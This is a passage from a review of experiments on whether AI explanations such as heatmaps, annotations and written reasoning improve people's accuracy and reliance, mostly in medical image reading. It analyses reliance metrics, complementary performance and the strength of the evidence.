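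To show that an explanation makes no useful difference, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a gain would be useful, then show that all plausible effects are smaller. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) treated changes of up to about 5 points as negligible and required 95% of the estimated probability to lie within that range. When they compared a display containing a written explanation, SHAP values and error statistics with a basic one, only 34.8% of the probability lay within the range. Their conclusion that the written explanations do not improve accuracy is therefore too strong for this task. The judges were also language models standing in for people.

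### Preregistration and reporting

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy and increase reliance on the AI. They found more reliance but no significant change in accuracy, and because they had registered their predictions, readers can see that one failed. Without a registered plan, researchers can measure many outcomes and report whichever looks best. With ten independent outcomes, no real effects and a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 40%.

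The FDA asks developers to fix the main outcomes in advance and to justify the numbers of readers and cases. The protocol should also describe the readers' experience and training, the randomisation, the method for establishing the true diagnosis and the criteria for success. Confidence intervals should reflect variation among both readers and cases. For publication, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues, 2024) covers general reporting, and authors should add screenshots of exactly what readers in each arm saw.

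Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard set of outcomes for studies of AI-assisted image reading. A project registered with the COMET Initiative, *Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation*, aims to produce one by July 2028, along with guidance on study design. Its organisers consider accuracy necessary but not enough, because equally accurate tools can affect clinicians' behaviour differently.

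### Common faults in published studies

| Fault | Sign in the paper |
|---|---|
| No prediction-only arm | The only comparison is "with AI" against "without AI" |
| Fixed order of conditions | Everyone worked without the explanation first, or the paper does not give the order |
| Artificial error rate | Every participant saw the same preset share of errors, and the total is not recalculated for normal use |
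| Students standing in for professionals | The methods describe students or online workers, but the conclusion refers to doctors or analysts |
| Many outcomes, one reported | The methods list several measures, but the results give only one, or a different one from the registered plan |

Readers can partly correct for an artificial error rate if the paper reports results separately for right and wrong predictions. If half the participants in a crossover started in each condition, readers can also check whether the first session alone gives the same result. Reanalysis cannot make up for a missing prediction-only arm.

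## Reading the results: reliance, errors and net benefit

An explanation can raise users' average accuracy just by making them follow the model more often. If the model is usually right, users gain more from its correct predictions than they lose from its mistakes, even if they become worse at noticing those mistakes. Reporting users' accuracy separately for the model's correct and incorrect predictions shows whether this has happened.

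### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers can measure both if users answer before seeing the prediction. Only the cases where the prediction contradicts the first answer count, because a user who already agreed with the model has not had to choose. For questions with two possible answers, the rates are

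$$O=\frac{\text{wrong predictions adopted}}{\text{wrong predictions that contradicted the user}}$$

$$U=\frac{\text{right predictions rejected}}{\text{right predictions that contradicted the user}}$$

Appropriate reliance requires both over-reliance (O) and under-reliance (U) to be low. Complementary performance means that people using the model are more accurate than either people or the model alone:

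$$A_{\text{team}}>\max(h,m)$$

Here h is the accuracy of unaided users and m is the accuracy of the model. If users and the model make independent errors, and users keep any answer that the model agrees with, then

$$A_{\text{team}}=hm+h(1-m)(1-O)+(1-h)m(1-U)$$

The first term covers cases where the user and the model were both right from the start. The second covers users who were right and rejected a wrong prediction, and the third covers users who were wrong and adopted a right one.

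This formula comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed ten datasets. On average, people rejected 66% of the correct advice that contradicted them and adopted 20% of the wrong advice. Suppose users with these habits are right 70% of the time alone and the model is right 80% of the time. In the second column below, an invented explanation makes them more willing to follow the model.

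| Measure | Prediction alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 66% | 50% |
| Over-reliance | 20% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The last row measures how well users tell right advice from wrong:

$$d'=z(1-U)-z(O)$$

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and d′ is 0 for users who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The explanation raised accuracy by one point but made users worse at telling the two apart. Neither display led to complementary performance, since the model alone would have been right 80% of the time.

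Both rates count a user's decision as right or wrong according to how the case turned out. But a doctor who follows a model that is right 95% of the time has made a reasonable choice even when the model is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore separates reliance graded by outcome from reliance graded by strategy. Under-reliance can also do more harm than over-reliance, as it did in a trial with head CT scans.

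### Lay users judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments showing that an average can hide a lot of variation. Nature Medicine published the work in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a nevus (a harmless mole). The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two, an accuracy of 83.3%. The photographs were split evenly between melanomas and nevi, and also between dark and lighter skin.

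One group saw the diagnostic model's prediction and its confidence. The other groups each saw the prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images or a written explanation. GPT-4V wrote the explanations. It received the photograph and the diagnostic model's label, with an instruction to explain that label, so its explanations supported wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

With AI, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The next table gives the change in percentage points for each display. The net gain weights the two changes by the model's accuracy of 83.3%.

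| Display | Model right | Model wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.2 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.6 |

Every explanation increased both the benefit of correct predictions and the harm from wrong ones, as we would expect if explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the model. In one case, the model mistook an unusual mole (nevus) for a melanoma, and the written explanation was "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A dermatologist might have known that a harmless mole can look like this, but most lay users would not.

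The quality of the text seemed to matter little. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and Xu and colleagues analysed the poorly rated ones separately. When the model was right, poorly rated text still raised accuracy by about 12 points more than poorly rated heatmaps did.

The evidence that text increased deference is stronger than the evidence that it improved accuracy. The gap between the effects of right and wrong predictions was 11.3 points wider with text than with the prediction alone (95% confidence interval about 1 to 22 points). The difference in net gain, about 3 points, was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

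### When the advantage disappears

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the model was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. The two effects cancel out at the accuracy m where

$$4.8\,m=6.5\,(1-m)\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=\frac{6.5}{11.3}\approx0.58$$

Lay users would do better with the prediction alone than with the prediction and text only if the model's accuracy were below about 58%, and at that level they would do better still without any AI. The same calculation shows that the prediction alone stops helping them below about 63%, and the prediction with text below about 61%. If all mistakes are equally serious, the text is therefore the better choice for almost any model worth showing to these users.

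The Grad-CAM heatmap added only 0.9 points when the model was right and subtracted 0.7 when it was wrong, so its advantage would disappear if the model's accuracy fell to about 44%. These differences are too small to support any conclusion. The confidence interval for the heatmap's net effect runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 4. Of the three comparisons, this one is the closest to an attention display, and it gives a developer little reason to expect a benefit.

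All these thresholds are approximate, because people may react differently to a less accurate model.

### When a missed melanoma costs more

In skin cancer checks, a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary appointment or biopsy, while a missed melanoma can kill. Suppose lay users check 1,000 moles, 100 of them melanomas, with a hypothetical model that recognises only 50 of the melanomas but 783 of the 900 harmless moles. Its accuracy is still 83.3%. If each display had the same effects as in the experiment, and the same effects on both kinds of mole, the changes compared with no AI would be as follows.

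| Display | Extra melanomas missed | False alarms avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 3.0 | 50 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 2.9 | 56 |
| Written explanation | 3.9 | 80 |

The written explanation still gives the highest accuracy. However, if a missed melanoma is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm, every display does more harm than good. If users will see the prediction anyway, adding text is worthwhile until a missed melanoma is about 35 times as bad as a false alarm. The model's accuracy on melanomas determines these results. At 50%, it is too low for any display to help users find more melanomas, although the model's overall accuracy looks respectable.

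In the experiment, AI raised accuracy on nevi by 11.1 points and on melanomas by only 0.5, a change that was not statistically significant. People raised fewer false alarms but missed about as many melanomas as before. Xu and colleagues report these figures for all four displays together, so they don't show whether text changed the number of missed melanomas. A study meant to support a purchase should report both kinds of mistake for each display.

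### Primary care physicians

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs, most showing one of four conditions, such as Lyme disease or eczema, and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The model was right about 79% of the time. Without the model, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases.

The prediction alone raised this figure by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four displays. Clinicians performed best on average with only a prediction, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of about 21 points with the written explanation to a gain of about 4. The experiment provides no evidence that physicians need the explanation, but it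 doesn't establish that the explanation harms them.

Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any display, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. The difficulty of the task may partly explain this result. People who are right 11.5% of the time cannot lose 21 percentage points, as the lay users did, and a physician who adopted a wrong prediction would usually have been wrong anyway. Counting how often physicians switched to the model's wrong diagnosis would be more informative. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task does support the role of expertise, since a larger share of students than physicians were right only when the model was right.

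Written explanations may have helped the physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. That ability could be useful in a clinic that sends doubtful cases to a specialist.

Some participants saw the AI's output before giving any answer. Among physicians given written explanations, this order added 19 percentage points to the share who were right only when the model was right. Final accuracy did not depend on the order in either experiment.

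### Complementary performance

The lay users reached 75.8% with a model that was right 83.3% of the time, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every prediction. This is a common result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. (Guo and colleagues describe this as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, but the number counts effect sizes, and many experiments supplied several.)

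Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

Explanations made no significant difference. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, human-AI teams had a g of −0.25 across the 142 effect sizes with explanations and −0.21 across the 228 without them. This is weaker evidence than experiments that included a group shown only the AI's predictions would give, because it compares different experiments, whose tasks, models and participants may also have varied.

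The relative skill of people and AI mattered much more. Combinations of the two outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
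| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their suggested reason is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

A fair test of explanations therefore needs a model that is about as accurate as its users. Otherwise, an explanation can raise accuracy simply by persuading people to follow a model that is more accurate than they are. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three datasets that included the book and beer reviews described earlier. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

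More recent evidence seems to favour explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments involving generative AI. The October 2026 update covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But in the 171 effect sizes from comparisons that also included the AI alone, human–AI combinations still did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

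The result on explanations does not contradict Bansal and colleagues' experiments, because a gain over unaided people can come entirely from deferring more to a good model. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

### Explanations that make checking easy

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can lead to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the user check the answer. In their main example, an AI classifies a maze as solvable and highlights a path through it. Finding a path may take a long time, but the user can follow the highlighted one in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations of predictions don't allow such a check. For example, a list of the factors behind a forecast that a defendant will reoffend does not show whether the forecast is right.

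To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's prediction. All five results where it did, including one from a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, showed complementary performance, meaning that people working with the AI did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but the gain also appeared when people saw only the prediction and its confidence.

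The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. Checking can also confirm an answer without being able to refute it. For example, a highlighted path that crosses a wall is invalid, but the maze may still have another way through.

The dermatology results for lay users fit the argument well. These users could not check whether an uneven border meant cancer, and none of the explanations reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Even the similar images did not let users test a prediction, because the software retrieved only images with the predicted label. For example, it showed three images of melanomas to a user whose mole it had wrongly labelled a melanoma.

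The physicians' results are harder to explain, because physicians should be better at checking a written reason against a photograph, yet they gained least from the text. Perhaps they knew too little about these conditions to check it, as their unaided accuracy suggests, or the difference between displays was due to chance. Researchers could test the argument better by giving the same users two explanations of the same predictions, only one of which can be checked quickly.

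If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness matters little for individual decisions. An attention display should help most when the highlighted item answers the question by itself, such as a sentence in a patient's notes that records the diagnosis, and least when the user sees which factors had high weights but still has to guess what they mean for the outcome.

### Combining independent judgements

Another option is to stop asking people to judge the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. With two possible answers and independent errors, the accuracy is

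$$A_{\text{tie-break}}=hm+h(1-m)h+(1-h)mh$$

For users who are right 70% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time, this gives 82.6% accuracy. That is higher than the model's accuracy and the 75.4% that users reached with the prediction alone. The second person would have to decide 38% of the cases.

In the reanalysis, the tie-break procedure was more accurate than advice without explanations in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 points. It was also more accurate than 11 of the 16 conditions that Berger and colleagues classed as explained advice, although a few of those showed only an explanation or only a prediction. It was about equal to two conditions and less accurate than the other three. Those three came from the hotel review experiment, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so the second person did little better than chance. When dermatologists diagnosed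 skin cancer, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, but the tie-break procedure raised it by 3 points.

The procedure worked because the second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right, whereas people who received advice adopted it in 34% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who received advice. A clinic worried mainly about missed melanomas would have to check whether the AI mistakes it failed to catch were missed melanomas.

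The comparison also favours the procedure because the procedure uses more human work. Across the ten datasets, a second person had to decide 22% to 49% of the cases. A hospital with that much specialist time could instead give every doctor advice and send the doubtful cases to a colleague, but the reanalysis did not test this option. The result also comes from a simulation, in which Berger and colleagues paired answers that people had already given in other experiments.

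The result also depends on the second person's skill. In five datasets, when one of the best performers broke the tie, doctors and other participants of middling skill scored 9.7 points higher than they did with advice. When one of the weakest performers broke it, they scored 3.3 points lower than with advice.

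## Testing explanations of medical images with clinicians

Clinicians usually read medical images more accurately when they can see a model's prediction. Adding an explanation helps less consistently. In experiments that separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, the explanation raised accuracy by a further amount ranging from less than one percentage point to about seven, and the largest gains came from the weakest comparisons.

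In these experiments, researchers showed gradient heatmaps, outlines, arrows drawn by a radiologist, similar images or written text. None of the experiments displayed raw attention weights, and the gradient heatmaps are the closest to them.

### Gradient heatmaps

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, measured the effect of showing clinicians a heatmap. Thirty-five neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, decided whether tumours on brain scans were glioblastomas, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or lower-grade gliomas. They answered three times for each of 25 scans, first on their own, then after seeing an AI model's prediction, and finally after seeing a heatmap. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of an image. Jin and colleagues chose it from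 16 methods because it was the most faithful to the model.

The neurosurgeons' average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's prediction (p = 0.002) and then to 88.5% with the heatmap (p = 0.35). The model alone was right on 88% of the scans. The next table shows how many answers the neurosurgeons changed. They made 759 judgments in all, and the model was right in 670 of these cases and wrong in 89.

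| Change of answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **After seeing the prediction** | | |
| From wrong to right | 36 | 0 |
| From right to wrong | 0 | 8 |
| **After seeing the heatmap** | | |
| From wrong to right | 6 | 3 |
| From right to wrong | 2 | 2 |

Before seeing the heatmap, the neurosurgeons agreed with 47 of the model's 89 wrong answers. After seeing it, they corrected three of these but accepted two other wrong answers, so the heatmap did almost nothing to help them avoid the model's mistakes.

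Only 13 answers changed after the heatmap appeared, for a net gain of five correct answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the heatmap's effect would run from about −0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, which makes a large benefit on these scans unlikely. However, the neurosurgeons had already answered twice and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. The model was also wrong on only three of the 25 scans, so a different set of errors might have given a different result.

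Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed because they marked regions without describing any clinical features that a doctor could use to question the prediction. The neurosurgeons also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each heatmap matched their own judgement. The heatmap for one correct prediction scored only 3.1, while the heatmap for one wrong prediction scored 6.7, though Jin and colleagues raise a question about the reference diagnosis in that case. A heatmap that matched the neurosurgeons' judgement therefore did not guarantee a correct prediction.

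Heatmaps could still be useful if they exposed serious bias in a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial published in JAMA. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Some clinicians saw predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half saw heatmaps as well as predictions.

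The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The confidence interval for the effect of adding heatmaps to the biased models runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have prevented some of the harm or none of it. Even a gain of 7.2 points would not have offset the 11.3-point loss from using the biased models.

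Radiologists have had similar trouble with mammograms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which they read mammograms with Grad-CAM heatmaps. It concludes that this transparency is necessary but not sufficient to protect them from the AI's errors.

### Named signs of melanoma

A display can also name the medical feature it marks. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a model to detect signs that dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole. The model diagnosed a melanoma if it found at least two of these signs. The screen listed the signs and outlined the regions where the model had detected them.

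The study had three phases and involved 116 clinicians. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 66.2% unaided and 72.3% with the system's prediction. It was 73.2% with the explanation as well, but that 0.9-point increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Yet the clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the system by 18% compared with the prediction alone.

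They also agreed with the model in 79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%. When the model was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this second increase was not statistically significant (confidence interval -1.2 to 10.9 percentage points). On this evidence, a hospital could not rule out a substantial increase in over-reliance on the model. In the last phase, clinicians also learned how certain the model was, so these increases cannot be attributed to the explanation alone.

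In a second experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed eight melanomas and eight harmless moles while software tracked their eye movements. Their accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation as well (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half a correct diagnosis per dermatologist over the 16 images. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

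Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the better result. The dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, whereas participants in the earlier study also had to rate their confidence and trust. The new model was more accurate, and the dermatologists saw only its highest-confidence explanation. The earlier study showed every detected sign, including doubtful ones, which may have confused participants.

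These reasons are plausible, but the difference between the two results may be due to chance. The gains were 0.9 and 2.8 points, and a rough calculation from the published statistics gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that difference. In the second study, the gain was not significant among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye-tracking device in a more controlled setting (84.0% against 86.3%, p = 0.31).

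A more serious problem is that everyone in the second study diagnosed the images with the prediction alone and then again with the explanation. Some of the improvement could have come from the second look. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but the studies they cite used radiology images.

### Arrows and outlines on X-rays and head scans

An annotation that marks an abnormality precisely should be easier to use than a coarse heatmap. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly ideal annotations. A radiologist wrote the diagnoses and drew arrows pointing to the evidence on each X-ray. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians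 in internal or emergency medicine. Each saw eight cases, four with arrows and four without, and the analysis included six of the cases.

The arrows raised internal and emergency physicians' accuracy by 5.7 points (p = 0.042) and radiologists' accuracy by 3.4 points (p = 0.120). The 2.3-point difference between these gains could easily be due to chance, so it only weakly supports Gaube and colleagues' conclusion that non-experts benefit more. Radiologists also had less room to improve, since they reached 94.6% with annotated AI advice. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably too.

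The advice in this experiment was always correct, and an answer counted as accurate if the physician agreed with it. Anything that made physicians more likely to accept advice would therefore have raised their accuracy. The experiment shows that precise arrows can persuade physicians to accept a correct diagnosis, but a hospital also needs to know what happens when the arrows point to the wrong place. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice.

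*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that included wrong advice. In it, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with a plain prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Because the order was random, an extra look at the scan did not always coincide with the explanation, which avoids the main weakness of the melanoma studies.

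Gaube and colleagues report that the annotations reduced under-reliance and improved accuracy, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. Their abstract doesn't give the size of the gain over showing the prediction alone. The Lancet Digital Health has since published the trial, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its results. The main figure is an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28), which would raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to about 88%. But this compares correct annotated advice with no AI, so it combines the effects of the prediction and the annotation.

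Yesil's summary compares annotated with plain advice only on usefulness, which readers rated 0.12 higher for annotated advice. This small difference in opinion doesn't show whether annotations improved diagnosis. Before paying for annotations, a hospital that already has the plain predictions should ask how much readers' accuracy differed between the two AI sessions, separately for correct and incorrect predictions. It should not expect to save time, because even correct annotated advice did not significantly shorten reading time compared with no AI.

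Readers in this trial lost more by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, partly because the AI was right on 80% of the scans. This gave readers four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. *Calibrating Reliance* also found that ignoring good advice was the more common and more harmful problem, in simulations with over 300 medical professionals across six diagnostic settings.

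*AI influences diagnostic decisions*, published by the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which over-reliance on AI was a concern. The experiment compared local explanations, which highlight parts of the image, with global ones, which show similar images from past cases. Physicians tended to trust the AI more quickly with local explanations, whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. The difference was small, and most physicians did not overcome the wrong diagnosis with either type.

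Many product studies do not allow this kind of analysis. *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT* (Novak et al., 2026) tested software that lists abnormalities on head scans and marks their location with an overlay. With the software, readers found 89.7% of critical abnormalities instead of 82.8%, but the share of scans they correctly cleared fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. No group of readers saw the predictions without the overlay, so the study could not measure how much the overlay contributed to either change.

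### Similar images and written reasoning

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues used a model that estimates the age of a pregnancy by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of images from its training data. The explanation showed these matching parts along with heatmaps. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar each judged 65 images in three stages. Their average error fell from 23.5 days unaided to 15.7 with the model's estimate (p = 0.008), and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation (p = 0.6).

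With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed a useful gain. Responses to the explanations varied widely. With the explanation, one participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between helpfulness ratings and the change in error), but they gave these ratings after the task. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used these characteristics to decide which staff should see the explanations.

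The task may also have encouraged clinicians to follow the model. Sonographers normally measure a fetus to estimate its age, and they had no training in judging age by eye. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so they would have done better still by accepting its estimates. The explanations did not significantly increase how closely the sonographers followed the model.

Written reasoning has produced the largest gain over a plain prediction. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some worked without AI. Others saw a plain diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy exceeded that of the unaided group by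 5.0 points with the plain diagnosis, 2.5 with the list and 12.2 with the reasoning. The 7.2-point advantage of the reasoning over the plain diagnosis was statistically significant (p = 0.040).

However, asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases with the reasoning and 75% without it. If radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnoses, this difference could account for up to about five of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where every version of the output was right or every version was wrong. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. In a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, radiologists still did better with the reasoning (p = 0.016), so some benefit is possible.

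Spitzer and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helps doctors detect errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. They gave the wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases with the reasoning and in 25% to 31% with the plain diagnosis. The reasoning's advantage over the plain diagnosis came mainly from cases where GPT-4 was right.

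### Pathologists and tissue slides

Attention heatmaps are more common in pathology than in most other kinds of medical imaging, but the pathology studies described earlier did not measure how heatmaps affect diagnoses. In those studies, pathologists outlined tumours, picked out visual features or said whether they believed a prediction. None had them diagnose slides with and without the heatmap while keeping the prediction the same.

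Pathologists can benefit from other kinds of overlay. In *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes for Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018) asked six pathologists to read 70 slides with and without software that outlined likely tumour. With the outlines, the pathologists found 91% of very small metastases instead of 83%, and spent 61 seconds instead of 116 on slides containing them. The outlines were the model's predictions for small regions of tissue, so the study supports showing pathologists where a tumour might be, but it doesn't show that explaining a diagnosis of the whole slide helps them.

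An attention heatmap could save time in the same way, because a slide is very large and a pathologist can zoom in on a bright patch and check it. But pathologists who searched only the bright areas might miss disease elsewhere.

A laboratory could test this by showing every pathologist the slide-level prediction and adding the heatmap for half of the slides. It should count missed metastases inside and outside the bright areas and measure the time spent on each slide. Slides where the heatmap misses a small tumour would be particularly useful for checking whether pathologists stop searching too soon.

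### How strong the evidence is

The published literature is larger than this set of experiments but generally weaker. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The reviewers rated only eight (15.7%) at low risk of bias. They excluded 90 other papers at the last stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

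The rating depends heavily on the number of clinicians. A study with fewer than 10 clinicians counts as high risk, and one with 10 to 19 as moderate risk at best, however good its methods. Ud Din and colleagues admit that these limits are somewhat arbitrary. A small crossover study that measured diagnoses can be more informative than a questionnaire with 50 doctors. Having many readers also cannot make up for a lack of model errors, as in the neurosurgery study.

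Ud Din and colleagues find that explanations based on examples or medical concepts are associated with better ratings and decisions in several studies. Explanations that highlight parts of the image are more often associated with better ratings, while their effect on decisions is less clear. Attention heatmaps belong to this second group, which is a reason for caution. But the pattern comes from comparing studies with different tasks and clinicians. The experiments above only partly fit it, because the named signs of melanoma brought a significant gain in one of two studies, and the matching ultrasound images brought none.

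### What may account for the differences

One possible reason is that some clinicians had more room to improve than others. The next table compares the accuracy of clinicians who saw the model's prediction with that of the model alone. In the melanoma studies, the model's accuracy was measured on more images than each clinician saw.

| Study | Clinicians with the prediction | Model alone | Change with the explanation |
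|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 87.7% | 88.0% | +0.8 points |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 72.3% | 81% | +0.9 points |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 79.9% | 86.5% | +2.8 points |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 15.7 days' error | 9.4 days' error | 1.4 days less error |

The neurosurgeons were already about as accurate as the model, so following it more often would have barely improved their accuracy. The heatmap could have made much difference only by helping them reject the model's mistakes. In the first melanoma study, clinicians could have gained almost nine points by accepting every prediction, but the explanation added only 0.9 points, so room for improvement did not guarantee that an explanation would help much.

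Expertise does not consistently explain the results either. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians with less radiology training seemed to benefit more. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining moles with a magnifying instrument) gained slightly more from the explanation, with a correlation of 0.2. The second melanoma study found no relationship, although it measured years of experience instead of how often dermatologists used dermoscopy. Lay users and primary care physicians also responded differently to explanations of skin conditions.

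Some of these findings may conflict because the displays gave different kinds of information. An arrow can show an emergency physician an abnormality that a radiologist would have found anyway. A list of dermoscopic signs is more useful to someone who knows what the signs look like and can check for them. If this is right, developers should choose a display for a particular group of users instead of assuming that beginners always need more explanation.

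The difficulty of the case also seems to matter. The arrows helped radiologists most on the hardest X-ray, and the annotations on head scans helped most when bleeding was difficult to see. An average over many easy cases could hide such a benefit, so researchers should define the difficult cases in their registered plan.

How precisely a marking locates a finding may matter most for attention displays. The clearest gains from marking an image came from arrows and annotations that pointed to a specific finding, while the gradient heatmap on brain scans added almost nothing. However, no experiment here compared the two on the same images, and the arrows were also always correct. A developer could test this by showing clinicians the same predictions with the model's attention heatmap, with outlines drawn by a specialist, or with neither. If only the specialist's outlines helped, a better method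 of locating abnormalities would help clinicians more than a more faithful display of the attention weights.

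## Testing explanations of patient records and treatment advice

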